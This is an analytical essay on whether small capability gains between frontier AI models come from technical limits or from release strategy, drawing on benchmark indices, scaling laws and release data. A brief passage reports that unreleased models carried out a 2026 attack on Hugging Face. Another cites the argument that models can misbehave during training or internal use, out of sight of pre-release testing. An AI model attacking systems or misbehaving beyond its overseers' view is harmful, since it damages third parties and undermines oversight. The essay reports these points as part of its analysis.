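# Small steps between AI models: how to tell technical progress from release strategy

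## The question and the possible causes

Frontier AI laboratories are companies that train general-purpose AI models at the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to their models and replace them often, usually with versions that do somewhat better on published tests. These small improvements may reflect the pace of technical progress or the way the companies choose to release their models.

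The model releases of November 2026 were typical. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models in ten days, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, three versions of Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on a coding benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), compared with 62.3% for the company's earlier Opus 5.5.

A run of small steps between AI models could mean that the technology is moving slowly, since a company with a much better model would have every reason to sell it. It could also mean that the laboratories already have the better model and are releasing it in stages. The public scores fit both explanations equally well.

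Proof that a company has a stronger unreleased model would not settle why its public models improve in small steps. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources also said that the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, which is a different cause from slow technical progress or rationing for profit.

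### From training run to public release

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce its errors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Those techniques make up post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for passing them.

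How much of the improvement comes from each stage affects the size of the steps between models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. A new pretraining run at the frontier is large and expensive, whereas a company can repeat post-training on the same base model several times and release the result each time.

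Engineers save the state of a model at intervals during training. Staff can test each saved state, called a checkpoint, and the company could in principle release it. A usable checkpoint may exist weeks or months before the final version, so there is rarely a single date on which the model came into existence.

Staff often start using a model before anyone outside the company can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its employees used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that staff at OpenAI seem to have used GPT-5.5 internally first, as Anthropic's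 staff did with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and that some models may never leave the company that built them.

Safety testing overlaps with this period. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months being tested and refined inside the company, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). OpenAI reported spending six months on this work for GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026).

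The model that reaches customers may differ from the one that came out of training. In distillation, developers train a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lowers the cost of serving each user. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected laboratories to keep their largest base models to themselves and sell only distilled versions, but this was a forecast rather than a report of any company's practice.

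Finally, the company decides who gets access. It can offer the model to everyone (general availability) or only to selected users (restricted release), and it can do both with one model. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic offers Mythos mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

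### Step, rate, frontier and lag

A *step* is the gain in measured capability from one release to the next, and the *rate of progress* is the gain per unit of time. If a laboratory gains twelve points in a year on some capability scale, its rate is the same whether it releases one model or six, but its steps are twelve points with one release and average two points with six. Much of the confusion about "small improvements" comes from mistaking a step for a rate.

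The *public frontier* is the best capability that people outside the laboratories can use at a given date, and the *internal frontier* is the best that exists inside a laboratory at that date, released or not. Release to a limited group of partners falls between the two. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the AI Futures notes blog, does not count it as public deployment because it probably misses most of the benefits. That convention makes sense here too, because ordinary users cannot test or buy what only partners can reach.

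The *release lag* is the time between a laboratory first having a capability and releasing it to the public. It is measured for the capability rather than the named product, so if a company ships a weakened version of its best model, the lag starts when the company first had a model as good as the weakened one.

A little algebra connects these quantities. Let *I(t)* stand for the internal frontier at time *t*, and *L* for the release lag. With frequent releases, the public frontier is then roughly

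*P(t) = I(t − L)*.

Suppose the internal frontier rises by *g* points a month and the public frontier lags it by a constant *L* months. The public frontier also rises by *g* points a month, but stays *g × L* points lower. If the company releases a model every *T* months, each step is *g × T* points. A constant lag therefore keeps the public frontier behind the internal one without slowing its progress, while the interval between releases determines the size of the steps.

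The public rate of progress is lower than the internal rate, *g*, only while the lag between development and release is growing. If the lag grows by *k* months each month, the public rate is *g × (1 − k)*. When a laboratory clears a backlog, the lag shrinks and the public sees a burst of progress from earlier research.

### Four causes that can act together

**Gradual technical progress** can produce small steps between models without anyone deciding on them. If research yields many small improvements and few large ones, developers will have mostly small steps to release. Some evidence suggests that pretraining and post-training advance unevenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the pretraining measurements that Pachocki published as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2 and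 a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. On that reading, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from post-training. However, the measurements exclude post-training, and Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the pattern is an artefact of measurement.

Under **deliberate portioning**, a laboratory has a stronger model it could release, but releases a weaker one or delays the stronger one. It may want to avoid shocking the public (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in 2024 of avoiding sudden leaps), or it may see a commercial gain. In the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, competitive advantage came up 12 times as a reason for keeping models internal, and financial pressure came up 10 times as a reason for releasing them. The interviews concerned future models able to speed up AI research, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. The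 answers show which motives insiders and academics find plausible, but are little evidence of what any company has done.

**Release scheduling** is an easily overlooked cause. A company may ship on a product calendar, or bring a date forward because a rival has just launched. If it moves from one release a year to one every two months, each step shrinks to a sixth of its former size, even if the technology improves at the same pace and the company hides nothing.

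**Outside limits** include the supply of chips for serving customers, the time that testing takes, and the law. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers 375 model releases by four companies between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Of the 68 such cases in the dataset, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, and nine to other factors such as computing constraints, language support and product readiness. A comparison between regions cannot detect a delay that a company applies everywhere.

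These causes overlap, and portioning is especially hard to distinguish from outside limits. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, it came up that chips serving the public cannot run research at the same time. When a laboratory says it lacks the capacity to serve a model, it may have too few chips, or it may prefer to use them for research. Safety testing is similarly ambiguous, because the tests take time but the company usually decides what counts as passing.

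The fact that a company held back a model proves little about its reasons. Delaney and Acharya point out that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 while keeping back a model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics olympiad. OpenAI may have been portioning out its progress, or the mathematics model may have been a research system that was not ready to be a product.

The term "portioning" applies only when the laboratory could have lawfully released the stronger model, had the capacity to serve it, judged it safe by its own standard, and still chose not to release it.

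### The counterfactual test

The two observers disagree about what would have happened if the laboratory had released everything as soon as it worked. Would the steps between models have been larger, and would progress have been faster? An invented example shows that the two questions can have different answers.

A hypothetical laboratory, Alder, finishes one model every January, twelve points better than the last. It releases the gain in four quarterly steps of three points by selling weakened versions first. If Alder instead released the full model each January, the public would see one step of twelve points, but the rate of progress would still be twelve points a year. Customers would nevertheless be better off, because from January to April, for example, they would have a model nine points stronger than the one they get under the quarterly schedule.

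Birch finishes a model every three months, each three points better than the last. It releases every model in full, but testing each one takes a month longer than testing the one before, so the releases come four months apart. The public again sees steps of three points, at a rate of nine points a year. If Birch had released each model immediately, the steps would still have been three points, but the rate would have been twelve points a year.

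The size of the steps alone does not distinguish Alder from Birch, or either of them from a laboratory that finishes a three-point improvement every quarter and releases it the same day.

The test needs two stipulations. "As soon as it worked" has to mean the date of the first checkpoint that could do the tasks in question, not the date of the finished product. The comparison also has to hold the laboratory's research timeline fixed, which is artificial. Earlier release would bring in revenue sooner, and it would also let rivals use the model in their own research or distil it, as *Beware delaying public deployment* observes. These effects would have changed how the internal frontier moved, but nobody can estimate them with much confidence, so the test is usable only if it leaves them out.

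### Why the answer matters

Forecasters mostly extrapolate from public models, because those are the models with public scores. If the release lag has been changing, they extrapolate the wrong curve. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities and risks, gave an outside view of one company's unreleased models. METR put Anthropic's recent progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, while the technical documentation for an Anthropic model put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of models that Anthropic had not yet released.

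Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but not once the internal models are included. The numbers are less decisive. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the lower figure lies well inside it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgement.

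Regulators want to know whether developers are already using a more capable model where regulators cannot see it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests just before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. California's SB 53 requires developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments, and the EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose.

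Unreleased AI models can still affect the public. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holding a model back can also cause problems later. If a laboratory delays several improvements and then releases them together, people face a larger step with less experience of the smaller ones.

Finding the cause of a run of small steps starts with measuring the steps and the rate on a common scale. The next task is to estimate the steps that the technology alone would produce, then allow for the release schedule, which can make steps smaller even when nothing is withheld. If delay is still suspected, checking for it requires dates for when each capability first existed inside the laboratory. Stated policy and commercial incentives should be considered after the dates, because a motive for holding back is relevant only if there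 was a delay. All of these checks can be applied to the series from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and to the restricted and shelved models of 2026.

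## Measuring the size of a step

Once two models have scores on the same scale, the size of the step and the rate of progress are simple to calculate. Most mistakes come from the choice of scale, models and dates.

### A scale that lasts

A benchmark rarely stays useful for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the best models tend to score close to the maximum within one to three years. In Epoch's data, the first version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems. GSM8K could show a gain of at most eight percentage points, while the competition problems showed a gain of ninety, and neither figure fairly measures how much the models improved.

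The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out, researchers can normally compare two models only if both have taken the same tests. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

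*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three together from the whole table of results, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

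Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The scale's zero is arbitrary, but differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI intends a gain from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The same gain in ECI can look very different on individual benchmarks. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The two are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, but scores rise faster with ECI on ARC-AGI. When a model's ECI rises from 145 to 150, its expected score goes from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A company that quotes only its ARC-AGI result can therefore seem to have made a larger step than one that quotes only its WeirdML result, even when the two steps are the same size.

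Epoch calculates the index from benchmark scores only. It makes no assumptions about release dates, training compute or the company behind a model, so the method does not impose a smooth trend over time on the index.

Scores from different editions of the index should not be compared. Epoch AI refits all scores together when it adds results, so an older model's score can change even if nobody has retested the model. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in an earlier table and 161.71 in the edition of 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in the September edition, a step of 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 Pro in the same edition. Using GPT-5.5 Pro's earlier score would make the step look like 3.1 points.

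Epoch also changed the method on 4 November 2026. The ECI now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability. The published score is the mean of that range. According to a one-line summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The two anchors are still 130 and 150. But Epoch's most recent trend analysis used the September edition, so the steps and rates below come from that edition and aren't comparable with scores from the new method.

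A single index also averages over skills that improve at different speeds. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 overall, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but three points behind it on software engineering benchmarks alone. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, splits capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks with some independence) and older question-answering tests. A laboratory that concentrates on one of these may release a model that is much better for some customers but scores only slightly higher on a single index.

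Scores may also be inflated. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and may publish only their best results. Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent ones, which addresses selective publication better than it addresses tuning.

### Step, interval and rate

For steady progress, the earlier algebra reduces to

*step = rate × interval between releases*.

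At 15 points a year, a release every six weeks gains about 1.7 points, and a release every two years gains 30.

The measured rate is close to that. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the models that held the record when they came out, and found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For non-reasoning models, the rate was 6 points a year. In an earlier report, from April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures of capability it examined, with reasoning models as the main cause.

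All these rates describe publicly released models, because Epoch dates each model by its release. A constant delay before release would not affect the rates, so they can't be used to detect one.

A single step reveals little about the rate, as the models that set records from GPT-5 onwards show. The scores and intervals come from the September edition, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

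| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Days since previous record | Implied points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 | 61 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 42 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 23 | 32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 | 56 | 7 |
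| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 49 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 | 47 | 6 |

Measured one launch at a time, progress ranged from 2 to 32 points a year. Over the whole ten months, the frontier gained 12.5 points, or about 15 a year.

Much of the variation may be measurement error. The interval for Fable 5 is more than six points wide, while its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is less than one point. Because each record must be higher than the last, random error can add small upward steps to this series but never a downward one. Some of the smallest apparent improvements at the frontier may therefore be due to error.

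A change in the rate of progress is easier to detect than the size of one step, because many models provide data on it. In simulations for the Rosetta Stone project, Epoch AI could detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a new generation, but its ECI score was roughly where the existing trend would have put the next record. Epoch's September trend line, extended to Astra's launch date, gives a score of 165.3, and Lee's figure for Astra is 166. Lee's figure comes from a slightly later edition, but the gap between editions seems to be only about a point.

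Version names are a poor guide to the size of a step. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points above o3-pro, the previous record-holder. The later releases, up to GPT-5.5 Pro, changed only the number after the decimal point but together added 11.7 points. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5.

Product tiers cause a similar problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and their scores differ by three points, more than most steps in the table. Comparing a standard model with the next Pro model therefore overstates progress over time. It is safer to compare the same tier, or the best available version, at each date.

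If a company releases models more often while progressing at the same rate, each step will be smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, reported in November 2026 that Google was speeding up its releases and that Gemini 4 Neon was a small improvement over Gemini 4 Carbon. Without knowing the time between the two releases, we can't take that small improvement as evidence that Google's progress has slowed.

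### Why the industry looks smoother than any one laboratory

Suppose five laboratories all follow the same trend of 15 points a year. Each releases a model every ten months, so each gains 12.5 points per release. If their launches are spaced two months apart, a new model takes the lead every two months and beats the previous leader by only 2.5 points. Customers who stay with one company see steps five times as large as those in the industry record.

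When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it scored 7.2 points above the company's previous best model and 2.8 points above GPT-5 Pro, which then held the record. A Google customer would have reported a much larger step than someone following the frontier.

The leading model now changes often. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls GPT-4's time at the top of the ECI a record. In the September edition, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point in February 2024. The same table shows 17 changes of leading model between March 2023 and June 2026, nine of them from one company to another. The median time at the top was 49 days.

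Staggered launches explain only part of this smoothness, though. Most of it comes from OpenAI's own frequent releases, which set ten of the thirteen records between September 2024 and June 2026. Without the Google and Anthropic models, the average step in the record would rise from 2.2 points to 2.8, far short of the fivefold difference in the invented example.

A smooth industry curve is weak evidence that companies are releasing their progress in small portions, because companies that released everything at once would still produce a smooth curve between them if their launch dates differed. Evidence that a company is doing this has to come from its own series of models.

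### How a metric can create or hide a leap

Language models produce text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Suppose a task has an exact answer 20 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰. That is about 1% when *p* is 0.80, 12% when it is 0.90, 36% when it is 0.95, and 82% when it is 0.99.

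A tester who records only exact answers would see a model go from useless to good within a few releases, while one who counts correct tokens would see modest gains throughout the same releases.

This effect was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. They collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which performance was no better than chance up to a certain model size and then rose sharply. If such jumps were real, steady investment could produce sudden gains that nobody had planned.

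Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the choice of metric. When they gave partial credit for the same kind of arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

Harsh scoring seems to account for many of the reported leaps, but probably not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, the error they make in predicting text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics.

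The dispute was about model size, but it also matters for interpreting release dates. A sudden jump in a score does not show that a laboratory had been saving up improvements. Anyone who suspects this should first check whether the jump remains when answers can earn partial credit.

A demanding pass mark can also hide progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. This result matters to an employer, but it cannot show how much the models improved below the pass mark.

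Users run into the same problem with their own tasks. If the older model already handles nearly everything they ask of it, they will notice very little difference when a better one arrives. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

### Ceilings and test conditions

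The ECI formula shows why a benchmark becomes less useful for measuring progress as scores near the top. On ARC-AGI, a gain of 1.7 ECI points adds about nine percentage points to the score of a model that starts at the benchmark's difficulty, but less than half a percentage point for one that starts 20 points above it. A chart of ARC-AGI scores would therefore make progress appear to stop, even if models were still improving at the same rate.

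*A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, estimates how much precision is lost. In its toy model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points either way, but at 95% the margin grows to about 4 points, which is more than three months' progress. The post warns against taking the exact figures seriously, but the loss of precision follows from the shape of the curve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on that tier, so the result is nearly useless for measuring its step over earlier models.

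Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. One such condition is the harness, the software that runs a model through a test. It determines, for example, which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can still see. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. On launch day, the foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

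OpenAI's launch page gives the 99.9% score, which may fairly describe what customers get if the product has the same features. But subtracting an older model's standard score from it would wrongly count the 37-point difference between the two harnesses as technical progress. The harness does not explain the whole result, however. On the same page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls it a substantial advance and says that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

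Safety systems can also affect a score. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers flagged some requests as risky and sent them to older Opus models, which produced about 4% of the output. Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index. The score reflects the service a customer would receive, which may differ slightly from what the underlying model can do. Points on that index also don't convert to points on the ECI at a fixed rate.

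METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time rather than abstract points. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The figure is easy to interpret, but it grows by doubling. An increase from one hour to two is proportionally the same as an increase from eight hours to sixteen, although the second adds eight times as many hours. Steps should therefore be measured in doublings, because steady doubling looks like ever larger jumps on a chart in plain hours.

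When Epoch launched the index, it found that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that is still true, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months.

The size of the step between the newest models has become difficult to measure because the best models succeed on nearly all the tasks used to test them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as it stood in May 2026, METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If the next model also succeeds on nearly all the tasks, METR will need longer tasks to determine how far it exceeds that minimum.

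## What the technology alone would produce

Whether a step of two ECI points is small depends on what size of step we expect. The most useful comparison is with the steps we would see if every laboratory released each capability as soon as it had it. If those steps would also be small, then small public steps are not evidence that laboratories are holding capabilities back.

There is a good argument that technical progress alone would be gradual. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more compute, the amount of calculation used in training, and compute grows steadily each year. Researchers also find many modest improvements, few of which matter much alone. Capability should therefore rise smoothly, and frequent releases would bring small steps even if developers held nothing back. Each part of this argument is partly right.

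### How loss falls with compute

The best-known formula for the first part comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, now part of Google, and fitted this equation to the results:

*L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. (These letters are unrelated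 to those in earlier formulas.) The team estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model has to learn from less text. The best split keeps the two penalties in a constant ratio. Both are then proportional to compute raised to the power −*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is −0.0952/0.62, or about −0.15. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss, the part above *E*, by 10^−0.15, or about 0.70, a 30% cut.

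Suppose a model has a reducible loss of 0.25 and so a total loss of 1.94. Its uncertainty about the next token is then about the same as in a choice among 7.0 equally likely options. Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by 4%, to about 1.87, which is equivalent to 6.5 options. The formula produces no sudden jumps, and each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less.

These constants describe models from 2022, and later work has corrected them. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the equation to 240 data points recovered from a chart in the original paper and got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. Part of the difference came from rounding in the published figures, and part from fitting software that had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. With the new exponents, ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about 34%. The correction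 matters to an engineer choosing a model size, but the curve is just as smooth. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the main results hold even when the models' parameter counts are uncertain by up to 15%.

Predicting results is a harder test of the equation than fitting them. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the equation to the lower-compute runs in the same data, then used it to predict runs with up to fifty times as much compute. It was noticeably less accurate on those larger runs than on the data as a whole, and its errors grew with the difference in compute. Their own, more elaborate equation did better. A laboratory can therefore expect a much larger run to lower the loss without knowing precisely by how much, and a new model may disappoint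 simply because the forecast was wrong.

### Why loss is not capability

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which are routine. A large improvement on the few tokens that determine whether a proof or a program works can therefore lower the average only slightly, even though customers notice the difference.

Loss only loosely predicts performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists tasks on which performance appears suddenly, gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then recovers. It also cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, provided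 the pretraining data stay the same. Developers change their data between generations, so this evidence is of limited use here.

Post-training weakens the link further. It often draws out a pretrained model's latent abilities, and as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, models trained with similar compute can differ widely as a result. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers also train many small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has a higher loss than a larger model trained on the same budget could have reached. The developer has accepted less capability in exchange for lower running costs, which is a different decision from withholding a finished model.

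The average score across many tasks can rise fairly evenly even if performance on each task jumps, as long as the jumps come at different times. The smoothness of a broad index like the ECI is therefore some evidence about capability in general, but almost none about when a model will first manage a given task.

### Compute arrives in lumps

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Globaia, a group that charts AI trends using data from Epoch and other sources. Under the 2022 formula, that pace cuts reducible loss by about 22% a year, or 2% a month. If a laboratory could train a slightly larger model every month, the progress from compute alone would be almost imperceptible from one model to the next.

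Compute grows smoothly across the industry, but each company's training compute rises in large steps. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al.) notes that it is usually feasible to train a model of the largest size only once. New data centres also add capacity in large blocks. If a company starts a new base model every eighteen months while compute grows fivefold a year, each model gets about eleven times the compute of the last, and reducible loss falls by 31% in one step.

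Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs cannot keep lengthening for long because chips and algorithms keep improving. Beyond about nine months, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with better tools. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, though its 90% range is 2025 to 2029. Compute growth could then slow unless companies add chips faster. A slowdown in public progress at that point would have a technical explanation.

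### Modest improvements and large ones

In March 2024, Sam Altman described OpenAI's method on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*): "We multiply 200 medium-sized things together into one giant thing." He credited the line to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. Progress made this way tends to be smooth because it doesn't depend on any single discovery. If each of 200 changes makes training 1% more efficient, together they make it 7.3 times as efficient, and without ten of them it would still be 6.6 times as efficient. But if the company saves the changes up for one new model, customers get all 200 on the same day. Altman said progress felt "pretty continuous" to him, while his interviewer said it looked like leaps from outside.

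Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year, so developers need about a third as much compute to get the same result. The estimate ranges from two to six times a year. It averages many small improvements with a few much larger ones.

Hoffmann and colleagues supplied one of the valuable ones. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about as much compute as their new model, Chinchilla, but divided it differently. Putting both into the 2022 formula shows the effect:

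| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The reducible loss fell by about 19% with almost no extra compute. Chinchilla also beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. DeepMind had found a better way to use the same compute budget, but an outsider who saw only those two models could easily have suspected it of holding back improvements.

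### Reasoning training as a test case

Reasoning training produced the clearest jump in the ECI record. Developers give a pretrained model problems that a computer can mark, such as competition maths or programs that must pass tests. The model writes several long attempts at each problem. A checker marks the final answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones. With enough training, models learn to break problems into parts, check their results and abandon approaches that are failing. The gain comes both from this better reasoning and from the extra computation that longer attempts use.

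In Epoch's September 2026 edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130 in the summer of 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 5.8 and 6.6 points above that record. The full o1 added another 6.0 points in December. Every other new record in that edition, from GPT-4 onwards, was a gain of 0.3 to 3.2 points.

Measurement error cannot easily explain gains of this size. The lower end of o1's 90% interval is almost three points above the upper end of o1-mini's. For comparison, the record had risen by only 3.8 points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

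Another laboratory soon repeated the jump. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chat model, V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment because both models had the same pretraining. But the January 2025 reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only one point above the ordinary version from December, and both scores had wide intervals.

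OpenAI probably did not hold the method back for long. In the same March 2024 interview, Altman said of better reasoning, "We haven't cracked the code yet." If he was being candid, OpenAI had the method for at most six months before it released o1-preview.

OpenAI's release choices still affected how large the jump produced by the technology looked. Its best general model before the reasoning series, GPT-4o, scored about 129 in all three of its 2024 versions. If the company had skipped the September models and waited for the full o1, its scores would have risen from about 129 to nearly 143 in one step. Releasing early versions cut that step roughly in half.

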